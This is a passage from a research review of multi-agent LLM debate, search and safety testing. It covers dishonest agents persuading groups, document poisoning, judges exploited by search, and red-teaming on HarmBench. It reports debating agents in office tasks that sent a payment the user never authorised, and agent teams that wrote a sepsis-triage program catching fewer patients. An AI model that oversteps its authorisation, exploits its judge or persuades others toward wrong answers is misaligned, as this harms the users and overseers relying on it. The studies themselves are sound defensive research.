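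Cinquin and colleagues found that search can fail to help even when nobody is trying to mislead the scorer. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a second model to score the steps. Generating eight complete solutions and choosing the one with the highest final score gave an average accuracy of 72.7%. Accuracy was 71.4% with a majority vote among eight solutions and 71.2% with Monte Carlo tree search, which generated many more tokens. Always continuing from the unfinished solution with the highest score gave an accuracy of only 46.0%.

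The scores were less reliable for unfinished work. Their correlation with correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but 0.37 ten steps earlier. Judges may have the same difficulty with half-finished debates, since an argument can look convincing until the opponent answers it. This is a reason to simulate a debate to the end before asking for a verdict, even though this takes more compute.

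Joo and Klabjan suggest changing how the search uses the scores. Similar options probably share the same scoring error, so the program shouldn't keep only near-copies of the highest-scoring one. It chooses the set of options that maximises

$$\sum_i q_i s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} q_i q_j K_{ij}},$$

where $q_i$ is 1 if the program keeps option $i$ and 0 if not, $s_i$ is its score, $K_{ij}$ measures how similar two options are, and $B$ reflects how large the errors might be.

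Suppose a debater can keep two arguments and $B = 0.2$. Two versions of the same argument, with scores of 0.80 and 0.78, have a similarity of 1 and total $1.58 - 0.40 = 1.18$. The better version and an unrelated argument that scores 0.70 total $1.50 - 0.28 = 1.22$, so the program keeps this pair. If the judge has overrated the first argument, the debater still has a different one to try. In mathematics, this rule improved search by 17% to 35% on average and beat the alternatives in 14 of 16 settings. It hasn't had a comparable test in debates.

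### Checking whether a gain is real

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* still lists the exploitation of judges as an open problem. Researchers can detect some of it with a second judge that plays no part in the search. Suppose both judges initially give the debater's answer an average probability of 0.55, and after a longer search the first judge's average rises to 0.85 but the second's rises only to 0.60. Most of the first judge's increase then depends on peculiarities of that judge. The second judge should be a different model or a person. Researchers also can't use its verdicts to choose between versions of the search, because they would then be optimising for that judge too. TreeDebater's human listeners provided this kind of check, since models had scored the arguments during preparation.

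Two judges can still share a mistake, so researchers also need questions with known answers. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which evolves debate strategies on questions about hidden stories, measures a debater's win rate separately from the judge's accuracy. The win rate is the share of debates the debater wins against another debater, averaged over both assignments of sides. The judge's accuracy is the share of correct verdicts when two copies of the same debater argue against each other.

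Debaters with the same win rate can behave very differently. One might win 90% of its debates when it defends the right answer and 50% when it defends the wrong one, while another wins 70% either way. Averaged over the two sides, both win 70%, but only the first does better when it defends the right answer. If a longer search raises the win rate while the judge's accuracy falls, the search is making the debaters better at misleading the judge.

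Testing on problems with known answers shows whether the whole system improved, but not which part was responsible. To find out, researchers have to run the search without debate and give it the tokens the debate would have used. A system like EXACT could use them to explore more positions or rate each one more often. Researchers also need to run the debate without search, and to compare both with independent attempts followed by a vote or a final choice. The software studies checked repairs with hidden tests, so a persuasive but faulty repair couldn't count as a success. But neither study compared its system with independent attempts at an equal budget.

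## Adversarial tests: dishonest participants and hostile conversations

In the software-repair systems, every agent tries to produce a working repair. When outsiders run some of the models in a group, those models may not be working toward the right answer, so researchers test what happens when one participant deliberately defends a wrong one. They also test whether debate makes models safer when the user is hostile.

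### One dishonest agent in a group

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024), Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues gave one of three agents a wrong answer and told it to convince the others. The group debated questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law, and voted after three rounds. Accuracy was usually 10 to almost 40 percentage points lower than in an honest group.

Part of this loss would occur even if the dishonest agent persuaded no one. Suppose honest agents are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors. A majority vote among three is right 89.6% of the time. Replacing one with an agent that always votes for a wrong answer lowers this to 64%, because both remaining agents then have to be right.

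Comparing the first and last votes of the same debate gives a better measure of persuasion. With GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 points between the two votes. With GPT-4o, the change ranged from −6 to +9 points, so the dishonest agent had much less influence.

Longer debates didn't help. Agents that had adopted the wrong answer kept it, even in debates of up to nine rounds. Larger groups were more accurate overall, but their accuracy dropped by a similar proportion from round to round. A warning about a possible adversary helped with most models, but not all.

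Newer models resist dishonest agents better. In *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five agents answered, read one another's replies and revised once, and a judge model then decided from the final replies. Three of the five agents defended the same wrong answer. This turned 28.3% of the group's otherwise correct decisions into wrong ones with GPT-4o, 6.9% with GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra. The 3.3% is about 2 questions out of 61, and rerunning a group can change that many answers.

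A majority vote would have failed on every question, because the dishonest agents were the majority. The judge did better because it could weigh the evidence in the replies. At most 3.3% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one, although in one example both honest agents became undecided. But the judge is a single point of failure. When Liu and colleagues made the judge dishonest instead, the group lost every correct answer.

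Debate had mixed effects when the attack came through material the agents used. When the researchers planted false documents in the agents' reference collections, the group gave wrong answers 26% less often than a single agent. However, only three of the five agents had a contaminated collection, so a vote without discussion might have gained just as much from the two clean ones. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) reports a larger advantage in its adversarial test, where debate methods kept 54% to 58% accuracy while single agents and voting methods fell to about 20% or lower.

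In office tasks where agents could open files and take actions, and some of the material had been tampered with, debating groups took unauthorised actions 1.2 to 3 times as often as a single agent. In one task, the user had authorised only a change of address. A single agent made only that change, but the debating agents persuaded one another to recommend a payment as well, and the judge sent the money.

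Some of this increase is expected, because Liu and colleagues count a task as a failure if any participant oversteps. If each of five agents independently had a 10% chance of overstepping, the chance that at least one would is 41%. The payment is a more serious finding because it resulted from the discussion itself.

### Which groups and rules resist

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* tests whether an honest agent from another model family protects a group. For questions that all the honest agents answered correctly in round 1, it reports how often at least one of those agents was wrong by round 5. Every group had three agents, and the model from the other family was gpt-oss-120B.

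| Main model and questions | All honest, same model | One dishonest, same model | One dishonest, one honest outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The gpt-oss agent reduced the losses in all three settings. This may be because gpt-oss is better at these problems than Llama, not because it has a different origin. It also counts as one of the two honest agents in the last column, so part of the improvement may be its own steadiness. The first column has the opposite bias, because three honest agents have more chances to go wrong than two.

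Adding an outsider is risky if its honesty is uncertain. In hard mathematics, the honest agents finished with 42% accuracy in an all-Llama group, 71% with an honest outsider and 22% with a dishonest one. If $q$ is the probability that the outsider is dishonest, adding it raises expected accuracy when

$$29(1-q) > 20q,$$

which means when $q$ is below 59%. The paper's own method gives a break-even point of about 98%, but it measures the share of changed answers that end up wrong. That share was already 89% in the all-Llama group, so a dishonest outsider could hardly raise it.

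Another defence changes how agents weigh their peers' replies. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reported that groups of seven could withstand up to six malicious members on grade-school mathematics, and proposed giving more weight to confident replies. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, point out that a dishonest agent can lie about its confidence. In their method, each agent does the scoring itself:

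1. The agent scores its own reply and every reply it receives for correctness.
2. It discards up to $F$ of the lowest-scoring replies, where $F$ is the number of unreliable peers it is prepared for, but only those that score below its own.
3. It revises its answer using the rest, and the process repeats.

In one test, four honest copies of GPT-5.6 Sol faced three dishonest agents on competition mathematics. The honest majority ended up right on only 10% of the problems when agents trusted stated confidence, but on 93.3% when agents scored replies themselves.

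A simple vote would have done better still, because all four honest agents had solved every problem before the exchange and would have outvoted the three dishonest ones. A vote also takes only seven calls to the model, while the new method takes 91 over six rounds. The new method is more useful when the honest agents can still improve. On another mathematics set, with six honest Qwen agents and one dishonest agent, the four stronger honest agents improved from 68% to about 71%, and the two weaker ones from about 43% to between 55% and 60%.

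A dishonest agent trained to persuade is much harder to defend against. In *Persuasion from Within* (2026), such an agent cut the honest agents' accuracy from 68.9% to 25.4%. Confidence weighting raised accuracy to 32.3%, the method of Lee and colleagues raised it to 36.8%, and the best filter raised it to 46.1%. Agents trained to resist this kind of persuasion scored 68.8%.

A group can also look for signs of error without identifying the dishonest agent. *The Value of Variance* (2026) combines each agent's uncertainty with the disagreement between agents. On grade-school mathematics with one malicious debater, uncertainty was still 2.2 to 3.5 standard deviations higher for wrong results than for right ones. A system could send the uncertain cases to a person.

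The group's structure also affects how much faulty agents reduce performance. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), performance fell by 5.5% in groups with a leader above two agents that talked to each other, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in two structures without this hierarchy. Letting agents challenge one another and adding an inspector recovered up to 96.4% of the errors.

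### Debate as a safeguard

In a hostile conversation, the agents may all be honest, but the user wants a harmful answer. *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can correct one another's unsafe replies. Three small models answered a harmful request, read one another's replies and revised their own over three rounds. In the most successful version, a fourth model questioned the three models' assumptions and asked for clarification.

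A separate safety model, LlamaGuard, then labelled every reply. If any reply was unsafe, another model wrote a short lesson about the mistake and stored it for later debates. The researchers tried three ways of using these lessons: adding relevant ones to the prompt, training the debaters on them, and turning them into rules that block similar requests before a debater sees them.

The table gives the share of unsafe replies on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, for two trios of models. The figures for debates and revisions include replies from every round.

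| Method | First trio | Second trio |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| Revising alone | 32.9% | 37.0% |
| Peer debate | 28.8% | 34.7% |
| Debate with a questioner | 21.0% | 28.9% |
| Revising alone with written safety rules | 15.4% | 8.3% |
| Questioner, lessons in the prompt | 15.2% | 6.4% |
| Questioner, training on lessons | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| Questioner, lessons in the prompt and training | 6.1% | 2.3% |
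| Questioner, blocking rules | 3.6% | 0.2% |

Debate reduced unsafe replies, but debate without memory did worse than a single model following written safety rules. Debate did better than written rules on CoSafe, a set of conversations with less direct requests. There, the first trio gave unsafe replies 7.4% of the time with a single answer, 8.1% with written rules and 4.5% in debate with a questioner.

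The best results depend heavily on the blocking rules, which would also work in front of a single model. Measuring what debate adds to these rules would require giving a single model the same memory. Debate might still be useful for producing the lessons, because it uncovers mistakes that a first answer doesn't contain. Llama and Phi often began with a cautious refusal and then wrote something unsafe as the discussion went on. These unsafe replies are helpful in a test, but a product that showed the whole discussion would expose users to them.

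Asad and colleagues also compared debate with independent answers from the second trio. On average, 42.7% of these answers were unsafe, and drawing five instead of three barely changed that. For 29.7% of the requests, all five answers were unsafe. A selector that always picked a safe answer when there was one could therefore have nearly matched the 28.9% unsafe rate of debate with a questioner, without any exchange between the models.

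### Teams in which nobody owns the result

Debating agents all work on the same request. Many practical systems instead divide a job among agents, and mutual criticism then seems less effective. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them, which would bring the average to at least $1,445 even with no unnecessary treatment. The agents couldn't meet both targets, so they had to decide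 how much safety to give up.

Teams wrote programs that caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the programs single agents wrote. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and only 1 to 5 with two less capable models. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from the model's capability or from one test.

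The researchers had programmers review one another's work, assigned separate reviewers, or had the manager review everything. They then repeated each arrangement with instructions to focus on the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap, and neither did a group chat. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and permission to change any part of it, worked better but unevenly. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, but Opus 4.6 still remained 8 points behind in the recommender task.

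In the transcripts, agents in teams less often tested the complete program, noticed the missed patients or tried to fix the problem, which may explain why teams did worse than single agents. Across the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but the difference shrank to 3.9 points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours. This is a statistical association, and it was weaker in the recommender task, but it is consistent with the safety lead's success. A reviewer who checks one module may find nothing wrong with it, even if the whole system fails.

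### Why safety tests need several turns

A test with one message and one reply can miss failures that develop during a conversation. Each message may look harmless while the conversation as a whole has a harmful purpose. The model also builds on its earlier replies, so a small lapse can lead to a larger one. *LLaVAShield* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) adds that text and images that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination.

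Longer conversations are riskier even without these effects. If a model has an independent 2% chance of an unsafe reply at each turn, it has an 18% chance of giving at least one over ten turns. Similarly, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages will interrupt nearly 10% of harmless ten-turn conversations. A moderator that reads the whole conversation can use the context to avoid both kinds of error.

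Researchers have used tree search to find failures in multi-turn conversations automatically. Huang and colleagues trained a moderator on the results of multi-turn tests, keeping 756 unsafe conversations and adding 2,000 safe ones from an existing collection. People labelled the user's side and the model's side of each conversation separately, and marked which of eight main policy areas each unsafe side violated.

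The team then created 1,728 altered examples, bringing the total to 4,484. In some, the team rewrote the model's unsafe reply as a safe one and changed the label, to teach the moderator that a model can respond safely to a dangerous request. In others, the team removed the policy that the conversation violated and relabelled that side as safe, to teach the moderator to apply only the rules it receives. Another group contained only one side of the conversation.

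The moderator, LLaVAShield, learned to output a safety rating, the violated policies and an explanation for each side. Huang and colleagues report that it clearly outperformed general models and existing moderation tools. However, the safe and unsafe originals came from different sources, so a moderator could partly learn to recognise the style of the test conversations. The rewritten replies reduce this problem for the model's side, but the user's side still needs harmless conversations that resemble the dangerous ones.

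Developers can also use failures to change the model itself. In RedDebate, training on lessons from earlier mistakes lowered Llama's unsafe replies in debate from 15.8% to 4.6%, but Phi's stayed at 21.6%. Because this training may help one model and not another, developers have to test each model separately afterward.

### What a fair test has to report

RedDebate uses debate without tree search, and LLaVAShield's tests use tree search without debate, so neither can show whether combining the two finds more failures or leads to better repairs. As in software repair, testing this requires comparing the combination with debate alone, tree search alone, and neither method.

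All of these versions need an equal budget, including the tokens used by judges and questioners. Asad and colleagues made part of this comparison. A model revising alone with written rules used about 35% fewer tokens per turn than a debater, so they gave it extra revisions until the totals nearly matched. Debate still did better, although Qwen came close with up to nine revisions. When the goal is to find failures, researchers should also report how many distinct problems each version found, since a hundred variants of one mistake may need only one fix.

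The judge that decides whether a reply is a failure has to be independent of the search, which would otherwise exploit the judge's mistakes, as it did in the digit experiment. Even without that effect, a judge that wrongly calls 1% of safe replies unsafe will produce about 100 false discoveries among 10,000 safe replies. People who don't know which method produced a reply can check the results. Asad and colleagues kept LlamaGuard separate from the debaters and found that a sample of its labels matched human judgments well. But LlamaGuard's labels also determined which lessons entered the memory, so the results with memory need to be checked by another judge.

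After the repair, researchers need new tests with different topics and, ideally, a different way of finding failures. All altered versions of one conversation should go in the same set, either training or test. A model that passes 300 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 1%.

Tests of a repaired model also have to measure how often it refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything never gives an unsafe answer. Suppose a repair cuts unsafe replies to harmful requests from 40% to 4% but raises refusals of harmless ones from 2% to 12%. If one request in a thousand is harmful, then among 100,000 requests the repair prevents 36 unsafe replies and causes 9,990 unnecessary refusals. Asad and colleagues report that their debaters with memory kept similar accuracy on general-knowledge questions and seldom refused harmless requests. They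 also report that the lessons helped on tests the debaters hadn't seen.
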